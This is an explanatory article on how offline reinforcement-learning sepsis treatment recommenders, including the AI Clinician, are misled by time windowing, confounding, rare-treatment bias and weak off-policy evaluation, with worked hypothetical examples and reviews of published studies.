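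The spring experiment concerned one estimated effect, whereas Frost and colleagues tested whole policies in a simulated trial on 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts the simulator in place of animal studies before human trials of automatic insulin systems. Each policy controlled a patient's insulin rate for 48 hours. The time between decisions varied at random from 10 minutes to two hours, since doctors do not decide on a fixed schedule.

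The trial had four steps:

1. The researchers trained a program by letting it practise on the simulator, and stopped when it was good but imperfect. This program played the part of the doctor, and its decisions became the past records.
2. They made several versions of those records. One kept the real decision times, one treated every ten minutes as a new decision, and two used windows of two and four hours, with the one-step shift already applied.
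3. They trained three algorithms on each version. One imitated the recorded decisions, and the other two looked for better ones without straying far from the data. Each combination ran 50 times with different random seeds.
4. They let the trained programs treat six virtual patients that none of them had trained on, and compared the results with the stand-in doctor's.

The two algorithms that looked for better decisions clearly beat the stand-in doctor when trained on the real decision times. When trained on four-hour windows, all three algorithms did worse than the stand-in, and scored up to 60% lower than programs trained on the unprocessed records. Two-hour windows lowered the scores less, but the algorithms still did no better than the stand-in.

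The programs trained on ten-minute decisions did better than those trained on windows, but only one algorithm beat the stand-in, and by a modest margin. Frost and colleagues suggest that these programs had learned to choose doses as if they could correct them every ten minutes. In the irregular setting, a dose meant for ten minutes could run for two hours.

The researchers also estimated each program's performance from past records alone, as nearly all developers of medical recommenders must. They used fitted Q-evaluation, in which a second model learns from the records to predict the total reward a program would earn. The predictions were close to the real results for programs trained on unprocessed records. For those trained on windowed records, the predicted total reward was 1.5 to 3 times what the programs achieved. A developer with only the windowed records would have predicted a large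 improvement over the doctor when there was none, and might have started a trial in patients as a result.

The simulated trial has limits as evidence about sepsis. Real doctors act sooner when a patient gets worse, but the simulated decision times did not depend on the patient's condition. The simulator also tracks few readings, which Frost and colleagues say may make it more sensitive to lost information. No simulated decision lasted more than two hours, so every four-hour window merged several. In the sepsis records behind the AI Clinician, patients were off vasopressors most of the time, when there was no dose to misplace. The trial also tested only algorithms that estimate the value of actions or copy them directly. It did not test the AI Clinician's method of planning from estimated moves between states, though its developers also trained and scored it on windowed records.

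### One, two, four and eight hours in sepsis data

Four-hour windows are still standard. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) lists 13 earlier studies of sepsis treatment, ten of which used only four-hour windows. *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (July 2026) also uses them and notes that work on sepsis has consistently relied on the same data and set-up. In their 2019 reply to critics, Komorowski and colleagues said that later versions of the AI Clinician might use a shorter interval.

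Lu and colleagues reasoned that with unlimited data, shorter windows would always be better, because the state would be closer to the moment of decision and the policy could react faster. With limited data, the extra flexibility can make the policy unstable. Sun and Tang were the first to test this trade-off on sepsis records in a controlled comparison. Tang was one of the four researchers who counted the misaligned papers, and the comparison applies the one-step shift throughout.

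The study used 18,377 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III, all long enough to appear at every window length. It trained policies on windows of one, two, four and eight hours. Fluid dose levels scaled with the length of the window, so the same level meant the same hourly rate. The reward was 100 if the patient survived and 0 otherwise, so a policy's value equals its estimated survival rate in percent. The doctors' value was 94.1, since 5.9% of the patients died.

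A policy that decides every hour and one that decides every eight hours would normally be tested on different data. Sun and Tang therefore translated each policy's decisions so that they could score it on records divided into time steps of all four lengths. For example, an eight-hour decision became eight identical one-hour decisions. They scored the policies mainly with a form of weighted importance sampling, the method the AI Clinician's developers had used.

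| Test records cut into | 1-hour policy | 2-hour policy | 4-hour policy | 8-hour policy | Patients each estimate rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-hour windows | 95.8 | 96.3 | 97.6 | 93.3 | 26–50 |
| 2-hour windows | 93.5 | 95.2 | 91.4 | 91.8 | 45–81 |
| 4-hour windows | 94.9 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 | 144–163 |
| 8-hour windows | 94.1 | 94.1 | 92.7 | 94.1 | 306–341 |

These results are for one of two training set-ups, the one in which the program's estimate of what doctors would do stayed fixed. Sun and Tang conclude that the one-hour and two-hour policies did best overall and were the most stable. The highest figure in the table, 97.6 for the four-hour policy, is based on about 26 patients, fewer than Sun and Tang considered acceptable.

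The advantage of short windows is small and uncertain. On one-hour records, the two-hour policy scored 96.3 (95% confidence interval 94.1 to 98.0) and the eight-hour policy scored 93.3 (91.6 to 96.4), so the intervals overlap. On four-hour records, the first three policies scored almost the same. The pattern disappeared in the other set-up, where a neural network learned the doctors' habits while the policy was training. There, the four-hour policy scored highest on eight-hour records.

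The last column of the table shows why developers have been slow to give up long windows. A patient's stay contains eight times as many one-hour decisions as eight-hour ones, and each is another chance for the policy to differ from the doctor. The more often they differ, the less useful that patient's outcome is for evaluating the policy. The test set had about 2,750 stays, but an estimate on one-hour records uses at most 50 patients.

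All of these scores also come from windowed records, the kind that produced misleading evaluations in the diabetes simulator. Sun and Tang's study is therefore good evidence that window length changes the policy, but weak evidence about which length would be safest for patients.

### Keeping the real times

In 2020, Lu and colleagues used a different fix that avoids the weakness of the one-step shift. They cut the records into one-hour windows, but ended a window early if a treatment happened partway through it and moved any later readings into the next one. For the invented patient, a window would end at 08:30. The fall at 08:10 would be part of the state, norepinephrine would be the action, and the recovery would come afterwards. Lu and colleagues noted that this step was rare in reinforcement learning.

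Frost and colleagues recommend giving up fixed windows and using a semi-Markov decision process, a framework in which each decision lasts as long as it actually lasted. The value of a decision is then

r + γ^Δt V(s′)

where r is the reward collected while the decision was in force, Δt is how long that was, and V(s′) is the value of the patient's state at the next decision. In the diabetes simulator, γ was 0.99 for each ten-minute step. A dose that ran for 30 minutes counts the next state at 0.99³, or 97% of its value, and one that ran for two hours counts it at 0.99¹², or 89%. The program therefore knows how long each dose lasted, which a table of equal windows can't represent.

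*Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare* described in 2022 how nearly any offline algorithm that estimates the value of actions can be adapted to handle irregular decision times. But of the 50 studies of healthcare reinforcement learning that Frost and colleagues reviewed, only one explicitly modelled them, and 43 resampled their data into regular intervals.

Researchers use fixed windows partly for convenience, but the windows also have an advantage. When a doctor decides to leave a patient's treatment alone, the record often has no entry for that decision. A four-hour window still creates a row, with "no change" or "no drug" as the action. A method based on actual decision times has to work out when the doctor considered treatment and held back. This matters a great deal in sepsis, since Komorowski and colleagues count knowing when to start a therapy among the hardest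 decisions in medicine. The insulin simulator avoided this problem because it logged every decision.

A hospital can check a tool's timing without retraining it. Staff can pick a few dozen patients, find the moment in the original record when a doctor started or raised a vasopressor, and look up the matching row in the developers' table. If the state in that row includes readings from after the dose, the table has the misalignment error. If the low pressure that prompted the dose appears only in the next state, the shift has reversed cause and effect for that patient.

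## Checking for bias in the patients and their treatment

Even when every event in the data is in the right order, doctors don't choose treatments at random. They give more treatment to patients who look worse, and those patients also die more often. Heavier treatment is therefore associated with death in the records, even when the treatment helps. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication, because the reason for giving a drug (the indication) also affects the outcome.

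### How a helpful drug comes to look harmful

In a hypothetical group of 600 patients with sepsis, 200 are severely ill and 400 are mildly ill. A vasopressor lowers the death rate in both groups, and doctors give it mostly to the severely ill.

| Patients | Deaths with a vasopressor | Deaths without |
|---|---|---|
| All 600 | 66 of 200 (33%) | 56 of 400 (14%) |
| Severely ill | 64 of 160 (40%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
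| Mildly ill | 2 of 40 (5%) | 36 of 360 (10%) |

In the top row, the drug appears to more than double the risk of death because 80% of the treated patients were severely ill, compared with 10% of the untreated. Stratifying the patients, which means comparing only those who are about equally sick, reverses the result. At the rates in the lower rows, 100 of the 600 patients would die if everyone got the drug and 140 if nobody did.

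A treatment recommender also stratifies patients, since it compares treatments only among patients in the same state. The comparison is fair if the record includes everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the patient's outcome. Nguyen and colleagues point out that records rarely do, because doctors also act on an overall impression of the patient that they never record.

Suppose that 50 of the 200 severely ill patients look mildly ill in their records because their blood results are not back yet. The doctor sees their cold, blotchy skin and treats them like the other severely ill patients.

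| Patients as recorded | Deaths with a vasopressor | Deaths without |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 48 of 120 (40%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |
| Mildly ill | 18 of 80 (22.5%) | 41 of 370 (11%) |

Among the 450 patients recorded as mildly ill, the drug again seems to double the risk of death, so a program would advise against it. The program would predict about 50 deaths in this group without the drug, compared with the 59 that occurred. In fact 65 would die, because the 50 patients in the group who were actually severely ill would lose a drug that helps them. The advice would cause six more deaths instead of preventing the estimated nine, and the developer could not detect the error from the table.

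Statisticians can check whether treated and untreated patients resemble each other after adjustment. *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* applied such checks to reinforcement-learning studies of treatment, to see whether the checks could expose hidden confounding. It concluded that either the studies have a high risk of bias or the checks are not good enough to judge them, and that the studies can't be considered statistically robust in either case.

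Differences in severity can also bias a program through its reward. If the reward depends on a measure that mostly reflects how sick patients were to begin with, the program will favour whatever doctors gave to the healthier ones. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of drug treatment in a registry of 129,000 stroke patients, calls this reward-embedded confounding. Adjusting for who received the treatment does not remove this bias.

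### Too little treatment for the sickest

*Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019) was an early critique of the AI Clinician on this point. Jeter and colleagues noticed that in most of the 500 models its developers built, a policy of giving no drugs to anyone scored higher than the doctors' treatment. To find out why, they rebuilt the system from the published description, using 5,366 patients who had received both fluid and vasopressors. In one patient they followed hour by hour, mean blood pressure was below 65 mm Hg for much of the time between hours 20 and 35, and the rebuilt program recommended no treatment.

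Jeter and colleagues argued that the program had linked intensive treatment with death and so avoided recommending it. They added that nearly two-thirds of the patients in the data were comparatively healthy, which biased the whole model towards recommending little treatment.

Komorowski and colleagues replied that one "cherry-picked" patient, treated by a different model trained on a small and unusually sick group, showed nothing about the AI Clinician. They also found it odd that the patient's doctors had tolerated a blood pressure of 50 for more than ten hours with little or no increase in the vasopressor. Something outside the record probably explained this. They added that the scoring method can judge the no-drug policy only on patients who received no drugs, and these are the healthiest. The AI Clinician, by contrast, recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave.

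The objection to using a single patient is fair, but the developers explain the case by an unrecorded reason for the doctors' decisions, and unrecorded reasons make confounding hard to correct. Their point about average doses is weaker because an average doesn't show who gets the drug. A program could recommend more vasopressor than doctors overall while under-treating the sickest patients and over-treating those who are recovering.

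Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, found a bias against intensive treatment in their own work and traced it to how patients were grouped into states. They used 21,189 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III. Ordinary clustering of the readings often put patients with and without septic shock in the same state, although doctors had given those in shock much higher vasopressor doses. A program can't distinguish the two groups, and since the lightly treated patients did better, it recommends light treatment for all of them. The same thing happened in the second invented table.

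To fix this, before clustering they used a statistical method called canonical correlation analysis to find the combinations of readings most closely tied to treatment, death and shock. They then built 200 states from the top five combinations. Within the new states, doctors had given similar vasopressor doses to patients with and without shock, which suggests that these states captured more of what the doctors were reacting to.

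Some mixing remained after the correction. The corrected program recommended the largest volumes of fluid for patients in shock more often than doctors gave them, but it recommended the highest vasopressor doses less often. It also rated 69.9% of the doctors' decisions worse than its own, with 99% confidence. Liu and colleagues calculated that confidence by retraining the program on random resamples of the same patients, and they acknowledge that this method cannot detect a bias shared by all the resamples.

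Liu and colleagues also pointed out a flaw in how developers compare programs with doctors. Developers model doctors as choosing treatments at random, in proportion to how often each treatment was recorded for patients in the same state. But doctors give the heavier treatment to the patients who seem to need it. A doctor who knows more than the program may therefore get better results "despite having a lower policy value".

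### Too much treatment for patients who were recovering

Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, found over-treatment in the AI Clinician's own recommendations. They rebuilt the program from the developers' public code, using data from 20,090 admissions, and looked for patients for whom its advice was surprisingly aggressive or its predictions surprisingly optimistic. They then used the program to simulate what would happen to each of these patients if doctors followed its advice, and read the results alongside the medical notes.

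One patient was a woman recovering from heart bypass surgery. Twenty hours into her stay, doctors had largely stopped her fluid and vasopressors, and scans had shown signs of fluid in her lungs. The program recommended 848 mL of fluid over four hours and a vasopressor at 0.13 μg/kg/min. Her doctors instead removed fluid with a diuretic, and she went home in good condition five days after the operation.

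The tool based its advice on six patients. The patient's state appeared 632 times in the training data. Doctors most often gave a little fluid and no vasopressor, which they did 161 times, and 13 of those patients died. They chose the recommended treatment only six times, and all six patients survived. But if the two treatments carried the same risk, all six would survive about 60% of the time by luck.

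A program that picks the highest of up to 25 averages will often pick a rare treatment, because small groups produce the most extreme averages. Ji and colleagues looked at the 100 states in which doctors had least often chosen the recommended treatment, which together made up about a quarter of the training data. On average, the recommended treatment had been observed 6.4 times in each state and the usual treatment 154.5 times. Doctors' most common choice was no vasopressor in 99 of these states, but the program recommended a vasopressor in 87 of them, often at a large dose.

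Ji and colleagues also found a bias towards discharge. The data covered at most 20 time windows per patient, and many patients were still in intensive care when the data stopped. The processing ended each of these records immediately with the patient's 90-day outcome, survival or death. Because the program's only input is a patient's current state, it cannot learn that these endings occur only in the last window. It spreads them over the whole stay, and so predicts that a very sick patient might leave intensive care at any moment.

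In two of the five simulations of the bypass patient, she left within four hours of starting the vasopressor. Of all the simulated stays that ended in survival, 52.8% ended with the patient still on a vasopressor, compared with 4.9% of the real ones that ended within the period covered. A doctor would wean a patient off the drug and watch for a relapse before letting them leave. The developers missed this problem in their own check because they compared average lengths of stay, which matched closely (14.5 windows simulated, 14.4 real) even though short stays were far too common in the simulations.

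The same program can over-treat some patients and under-treat others. Where patients are at low risk and doctors rarely use a vasopressor, a few chance survivals can make the drug look excellent, which leads to over-treatment. Under-treatment can arise in states that mix moderately and very sick patients, because doctors use the drug often there and the deaths of the sickest make it look worse.

### Copying the end of treatment

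Some patients receive less treatment because they are dying. When the patient, family and staff agree to stop trying to prolong life, doctors move to comfort care, which aims only to relieve suffering, and often stop the vasopressor. The record then contains a very high lactate followed by a falling vasopressor dose.

Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, tested whether a model could learn this pattern as if it were good treatment. They trained two models on MIMIC-III. MedDT is a transformer that imitates doctors' doses and takes past doses as an input. HCT-RL, their own design, does not use past doses, gives less weight to the most common actions, and penalizes unusual advice.

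Researchers tested how two models, HCT-RL and MedDT, respond to lactate, using the records of patients neither model had trained on. They set every lactate value to the same number, left everything else unchanged, and measured how much treatment each model recommended, fluid and vasopressor combined. They repeated this at 15 lactate levels. Treatment guidelines call for more support as lactate rises. The amount HCT-RL recommended rose steadily, by about 10% in all. The amount MedDT recommended fell to about 15% below its starting point at moderate to high lactate, then partly recovered at extreme values.

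In a separate test of vasopressor recommendations alone, Ren and Liao lowered the blood pressure in the records, either by itself or together with a rising heart rate and lactate. On patients from the newer MIMIC-IV database, MedDT recommended *less* vasopressor when all three got worse than when only the pressure fell. MedDT had done better on the usual measures, reproducing doctors' doses more accurately and having a slightly higher estimated value (65.3 against 63.4).

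It is uncertain whether end-of-life care caused this. Ren and Liao inferred the cause, because the data had no labels showing when the goal of care had changed. The test also creates patients who may never exist, with very high lactate but no change in their other readings or doses. A model may behave oddly on such patients for other reasons. The lactate result comes from one training run of each model.

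HCT-RL's success is also only limited reassurance. It differs from MedDT in several ways, so the audit cannot show which of them helped. HCT-RL leaves out past doses, and the same omission led Lu and colleagues' models to recommend a vasopressor in every window. The lactate test would not catch that fault, because it measures only whether the recommended treatment increases with lactate, not whether the dose is sensible. Ren and Liao call the audit a necessary safety screen and say that a model that passes still needs a prospective trial.

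### What developers do about it

Conservative learning is the most common technical answer. It lowers the estimated value of treatments that doctors rarely gave, so that the program does not choose them on the strength of a few lucky patients or a neural network's guess. In the usual version, conservative Q-learning, Q(s,a) is the program's estimate of the total reward from action *a* in state *s*. For each decision in the data, training adds the penalty

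α [log Σₐ exp Q(s,a) − Q(s,a_d)]

where a_d is what the doctor did and α sets the strength. Suppose that three treatments have estimated values of 2, 2 and 5, and the doctor chose one worth 2. The part in brackets is about 5.1 − 2 = 3.1. If the doctor had chosen the treatment worth 5, it would be only 0.1. Training tries to make the penalty small, so a high estimate for a treatment that doctors avoided comes down unless outcomes in the data support it.

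*A Conservative Q-Learning approach for handling distribution shift in sepsis treatment strategies* (Kaushik, Kummetha and colleagues, 2022) added this penalty to an earlier deep model for sepsis. The original model had performed poorly in patients with SOFA scores above 15, whom doctors often treat with high doses of vasopressor. The conservative version stayed closer to doctors' decisions and recommended high doses for these patients too, which corrected a serious error, at least in this group.

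But the penalty corrects for too little data, not for confounding. In the invented table, 370 patients went without the drug and 80 received it. Both choices are common, so the penalty would barely change the wrong answer. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, which describes a conservative recommender for steroid treatment, says the method "cannot remove treatment-selection bias, residual confounding, or measurement error" and advises treating the policy as a source of hypotheses. Yan, Shen and colleagues make a different objection in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, that the penalty restrains each choice of treatment but does not control the condition a series of choices leaves the patient in.

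Agreement with doctors can also be a misleading measure of safety. Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, penalised treatments according to their distance from the nearest examples in MIMIC-III. The resulting policy matched clinicians' choices 86% of the time in the last steps of a patient's record, compared with 75% for the method it built on. Wanjari interprets a match before a death as a sign that the policy recognised a crisis. But if the doctor was withdrawing treatment at that point, the match would be the fault that Ren and Liao were looking for.

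A simpler safeguard is to allow only treatments that doctors often gave. The AI Clinician required at least five uses, which allowed its advice for the bypass patient because that treatment had been used six times. The stricter minimum that Choudhary and colleagues chose would have blocked it. No minimum protects against under-treatment, though, because doctors usually give no vasopressor in most states. In states where no treatment reached five uses, the AI Clinician's code recommended no treatment.

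Developers also try to remove patients in comfort care. The AI Clinician's code excludes patients who received a vasopressor, were off it when their data ended, and died within 24 hours of that time. This rule misses patients whose doctors agreed never to start the drug, and patients who lived two more days after stopping it. It also removes only patients who died. If a doctor stopped a vasopressor too early and the patient died the next morning, the rule removes that death from the data, which makes stopping early look safer than it was.

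No such rule can make up for missing information about a patient's illness, as another of Ji and colleagues' cases shows. The man had a large lung tumour and died after moving to comfort care, 12 days after his data stopped. The rule kept him because his doctors had treated him fully until then. The program's inputs apparently did not capture the cancer, and the program predicted survival in all five simulations with lighter fluid and vasopressor treatment. Ren and Liao prepared their data in the same way as the AI Clinician's developers and still found a model that cut treatment as lactate rose. Either the rule leaves in many cases of withdrawn treatment, or something else produced the pattern.

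### Whether doctors' choices vary enough

All these corrections assume that the records will show a treatment effect once the bias is removed. In *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024) tested this assumption. They reasoned that if doctors treat similar patients differently, and the difference affects outcomes, then knowing the doses should help a model predict those outcomes.

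Researchers trained 81 transformer models on hourly data from 33,779 patients in MIMIC-IV and a multi-hospital American database. The models predicted the change in three measures of severity, including the SOFA score, 6, 12 and 18 hours ahead. Some models also received the fluid and vasopressor doses given in the meantime, but their errors were almost the same as those of the models that did not. The errors also barely changed when the researchers gave a trained model doses shuffled between patients, or inputs indicating that nobody had received any treatment.

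One explanation would be that doctors all treat similar patients the same way, so the doses add no information beyond the patients' readings. Park and colleagues tested this by training models to predict the doses, and the models did poorly, especially for fluid. So doctors' choices do vary, but the variation made no measurable difference to patients' condition. This would fit the trials in which liberal and restrictive fluid treatment led to equal mortality.

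The result has other possible explanations. Park and colleagues say that their models may have failed to use the doses well, or that filling in missing readings may have made patients look more alike than they were. Confounding could also hide a real effect. If doctors give a helpful drug to patients who are about to get worse, the worsening can cancel out the benefit, and the drug will seem to do nothing. The study measured severity over a few hours, so its result does not rule out an effect on survival.

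Conservative learning and minimum patient counts keep a program's advice within the range of what doctors commonly do, where there may be little difference in outcome for the program to learn from. A better treatment might exist outside that range, but the data there come from a few patients whom doctors treated unusually, for reasons the record may not contain. More patients from the same hospitals would help with the small numbers but not with the missing reasons. A trial that assigns treatment at random would help with both.

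### Whose patients the data describe

Most sepsis recommenders were built with data from one Boston hospital, the source of both MIMIC databases. Testing on the newer database, as Ren and Liao did, is therefore not a test in another hospital. Park and colleagues describe the hospital as well resourced, with doctors who probably follow guidelines consistently. Consistent treatment makes the records tidy but leaves less variation for the tools to learn from.

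The records in MIMIC-III end in 2012, and Carey, McInerney and colleagues (2022) note in *Fair Reinforcement Learning for Maternal Sepsis Treatment* that normal practice has since moved towards more vasopressor use. The AI Clinician's advice to use more of these drugs than doctors did at the time may therefore be partly out of date.

Hidden confounding can also vary from place to place. Ren and Liao cite a review in which the share of intensive care deaths that followed withdrawal of life support ranged from 0% to 84%. A falling vasopressor dose therefore means different things in different units, and a model trained in one unit may misinterpret it in another, even if the patients are identical. Adding data from more hospitals does not necessarily solve this. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) warns that simply pooling records from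 different regions or periods can distort the estimated effect of a treatment, and argues that developers may need to correct for confounding and population differences together.

The AI Clinician's developers tested it only on intensive-care patients, but much of the important treatment happens earlier, in the emergency department. In *Challenges with reinforcement learning model transportability for sepsis treatment in emergency care* (2025), Nauka, Kennedy and colleagues, including Komorowski, examined whether the system could work there. They found that the measurements the model needs were often missing for emergency patients, and concluded that current models trained on intensive-care data are difficult to use in emergency care.

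The system's method of filling gaps in a record helps little with newly arrived patients. Someone who arrived an hour ago may have no earlier readings to carry forward and only a few laboratory results for finding similar patients. The system would still assign a state and recommend a dose, but much of that state would be a guess. Doctors give most of the initial fluid in these hours, so the system would have the least information when they make the largest decisions about fluid.

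### Race, sex and age

A recommender could give worse advice to some groups of patients than to others, either because the data contain few patients from those groups or because doctors treated them differently. *Identifying Differential Patient Care* (2024) aims to detect unequal care by doctors. It trains models on how doctors treated some patients with sepsis and compares the models' choices with the care that other groups received. Whether a recommender's own advice is unequal is a separate question.

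Carey and colleagues tested a recommender on one group, patients with sepsis related to pregnancy. They compared 74 such patients in MIMIC-III with 370 patients of the same sex and similar age. The groups had nearly equal SOFA scores at the start, and about 30% of each died within 90 days. The recommender was a deep model that earlier researchers had modified to avoid sudden jumps in vasopressor dose. It gave similar advice for both groups. Doctors had given the pregnancy group slightly less vasopressor, so their treatment differed more between the groups than the model's advice did.

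Carey and colleagues regard equal treatment as the fairest option while doctors disagree about whether pregnancy calls for a different dose. That is a reasonable default, but checking that advice is equal doesn't show that it is equally good. They also say that 74 patients are too few for a firm conclusion. With groups of this size and mortality near 30%, a comparison of deaths could easily miss a true difference of ten percentage points. They tried to rank the inputs by how much the program relied on them, but the ranking changed so much across ten runs that they judged the method useless for this purpose.

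The concern about racial bias has not yet been tested with data. Ren and Liao point out that decisions about end-of-life care vary with race, ethnicity and income. If doctors withdraw treatment more often in some groups, a model that copies those decisions could under-treat patients from those groups who might have lived. Ren and Liao did not check whether this happened in either of their models, and their paper does not compare men with women or older with younger patients.

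It is hard to find published comparisons of a sepsis recommender's advice, or its estimated benefit, by race, sex or age. Many of the models use age and sex as inputs, so their advice can differ between a man of 40 and a woman of 80 with the same readings. Until a developer reports results for each group, including the number of patients, a hospital has to assume that differences between groups have not been measured.

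## Checking the estimated survival benefit

Past records, however many there are, can't show what a tool's advice would have done for patients whose doctors did something else. Developers therefore use off-policy evaluation, which estimates how well a policy would have worked from data collected while doctors followed a different one. Some methods rely on patients whose doctors treated them as the tool would have. Others train a second model to predict the outcomes that nobody saw.

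### Weighting patients by agreement

Weighted importance sampling, the method behind the AI Clinician's survival estimate, gives each past patient a weight:

w = [π(s₁,a₁) / μ(s₁,a₁)] × [π(s₂,a₂) / μ(s₂,a₂)] × …

A patient's weight is the product of one fraction for each time window. The numerator, π(s,a), is the probability that the tool's policy chooses the treatment the patient received in that state. The denominator, μ(s,a), is the probability that doctors choose it. Most recommenders name a single treatment for each state, so the numerator is 1 if the doctor did what the tool advises and 0 otherwise. A single disagreement therefore makes the whole weight 0. If doctors choose the advised treatment half the time, and a patient received it in all three windows, the weight is 1/0.5³ = 8. That patient also stands in for seven similar patients whose doctors departed from the advice at some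 point.

The estimated value of the policy is the weighted average of the patients' total rewards G:

V = (w₁G₁ + … + wₙGₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

The effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted patients the estimate really rests on, is

ESS = (w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²)

Take five invented patients, with a reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death.

| Patient | Did the doctors follow the tool's policy throughout? | Weight | Outcome |
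|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes, in three windows | 8 | +100 |
| B | Yes, in four windows | 16 | +100 |
| C | No | 0 | −100 |
| D | No | 0 | +100 |
| E | No | 0 | −100 |

The doctors' value is the plain average, 20. The tool's value is (8 × 100 + 16 × 100) / 24 = 100, which would mean that every patient survives. But the effective sample size is only 24² / (8² + 16²) = 576/320 = 1.8 patients. If patient B had died, the tool's value would have been −33.

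Ordinary importance sampling divides by the number of patients instead of the sum of the weights. Here it would give 2,400/5 = 480, on a scale that stops at 100. This estimate is correct on average over many datasets but can be far off in any one. The weighted version stays on the scale but is somewhat biased. In 2018 tests on sepsis data, Gottesman and colleagues got unweighted estimates that were too large by many orders of magnitude. They took this as a reason to distrust the weighted estimates too, since both depend on the same few patients.

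Weighted importance sampling is still in use. In 2026, Sivaraman and colleagues used it to score their twelve-plan recommender on 6,928 patients whose records were not in the training data.

### How few patients count

If a doctor and a tool agree in 70% of windows, and each window is independent of the others, they agree in every window for only about 8 in 10,000 patients with 20 windows (0.7²⁰). For patients with four windows, the figure is 24%. Few patients therefore still count toward the estimate, and most of those had short stays.

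Gottesman and colleagues trained a policy with 750 states and 25 treatments on four-fifths of 19,275 patients from MIMIC-III and scored it on the remaining 3,855. On average, only 25 patients had a weight above zero, and they stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour windows, compared with 13 for all patients. The researchers then scored the most favourable case they could think of, a policy that always chooses the doctors' most common treatment in each state. Under that policy, 167 patients had a weight above zero, with an average stay of six windows. Even these counts overstate the effective sample size, because its formula gives a lower number whenever the weights are unequal.

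Some of the same researchers later turned these findings into advice for readers. In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) suggest asking of any such study whether the program had all the variables that influenced the doctors, how large the effective sample was, and whether the program will behave as intended on future patients. Because the effective sample is larger when a policy stays close to what doctors do, they conclude that these methods are better suited to refining current practice than to discovering new treatments. Old records therefore provide weaker evidence for tools that depart further from doctors' decisions, though these tools might have more to offer.

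The effective sample can also be small when patients' stays are short. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, the study of drug treatment after stroke, had just two decisions per patient, and its effective sample was still 94 out of 44,894. Doctors had given one of the six treatments to 59% of patients and another to fewer than 2%, so there was little data for evaluating a policy that favoured the rarer ones.

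Developers can make a program more likely to agree with clinicians by giving it fewer treatments to choose from. In *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning*, Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022) cut the usual 25 treatments to nine so that the records would contain enough examples of each. But their program decides every hour, which gives it more chances to disagree with clinicians.

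### Why giving no treatment can score well

Gottesman and colleagues also scored two policies that no doctor would accept, one that picks treatments at random and one that never gives fluid or vasopressors. With a weighted estimator that used no model of the patients, the no-treatment policy scored higher than both the doctors and the trained policy.

An estimate of a treatment policy's survival benefit can be misleading if it leaves out the sickest patients. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 are critically ill; doctors treat all of them, and 50 die. Of the other 900, doctors treat 500, of whom 30 die, and give no fluid or vasopressor to 400, of whom 16 die. Overall mortality is 9.6%. A policy of never treating matches the doctors' decisions only for the 400 untreated patients, so its estimated mortality is 4%. If 90 of the critically ill would die without treatment, and the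 other 900 patients died at the same 4% rate as the untreated 400, the policy's true mortality would be 12.6%. The estimate leaves out the critically ill because doctors treated all of them.

Training can push a program towards this same policy. Gottesman and colleagues noticed that their programs tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores. Nearly all such patients had received heavy treatment, and many had died. With no untreated patients for comparison, the programs rated minimal treatment, which doctors had never tried in this group, above heavy treatment, which had known deaths. The scoring method could not expose the mistake because it had no untreated patients in that group either. The AI Clinician's developers attributed the high score of their no-drug policy to untreated patients being healthier, but that explanation applies to any policy that the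 method favours for a similar reason.

### Lower mortality where doses matched

The AI Clinician's developers also made an argument that doesn't use weights. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the recommendation, and it rose as the dose given moved further above or below the recommended one.

Gottesman and colleagues drew the same plot for their trained policy, the random policy and the never-treat policy, and all three curves were also U-shaped. For vasopressors, they could not tell the curves apart.

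For a policy of never treating, the gap between the dose given and the dose recommended is just the dose given. Sicker patients get higher doses, so mortality rises with the gap. The other curves look similar because developers group doses into levels by quartile. Most doses are small and a few are very large, so the typical dose in every level except the top one is close to zero on the scale of the plot. Unless the policy recommends the top level, the gap is again roughly the dose given.

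Agreement between the software and doctors can mean little. By the AI Clinician's own figures, software that always recommended no vasopressor would have matched the doctors 83% of the time, against 58% for the AI Clinician, and the matched patients would have been the least ill. Adjusting for severity, as Tan and colleagues did for their reward, corrects only for the differences in illness that the records capture. Gottesman and colleagues advise against plotting mortality against agreement with the software, and suggest asking expert clinicians whether the recommendations make sense.

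### What the repairs can and cannot do

A developer can soften the policy so that it recommends its preferred treatment most of the time and the others occasionally. If a doctor gave a different treatment from the preferred one, the patient's weight then shrinks but doesn't fall to zero. Gottesman and colleagues recommend this, partly because a doctor might prefer to see several options with a confidence for each. But the score applies to the softened policy. If that policy chooses the preferred treatment 90% of the time in each window, it does so in all 14 windows in only 23% of stays. A hospital whose screens show just the preferred dose would be using a different policy from the one that was scored.

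Many developers also cap the weights. *EHR-MPC* (2026), which plans sepsis treatment with simulated patients, softens its policy and caps the ratios at 10. Capping stops one patient from dominating the estimate, but it distorts the result most for patients whose treatment the tool favours much more than doctors do.

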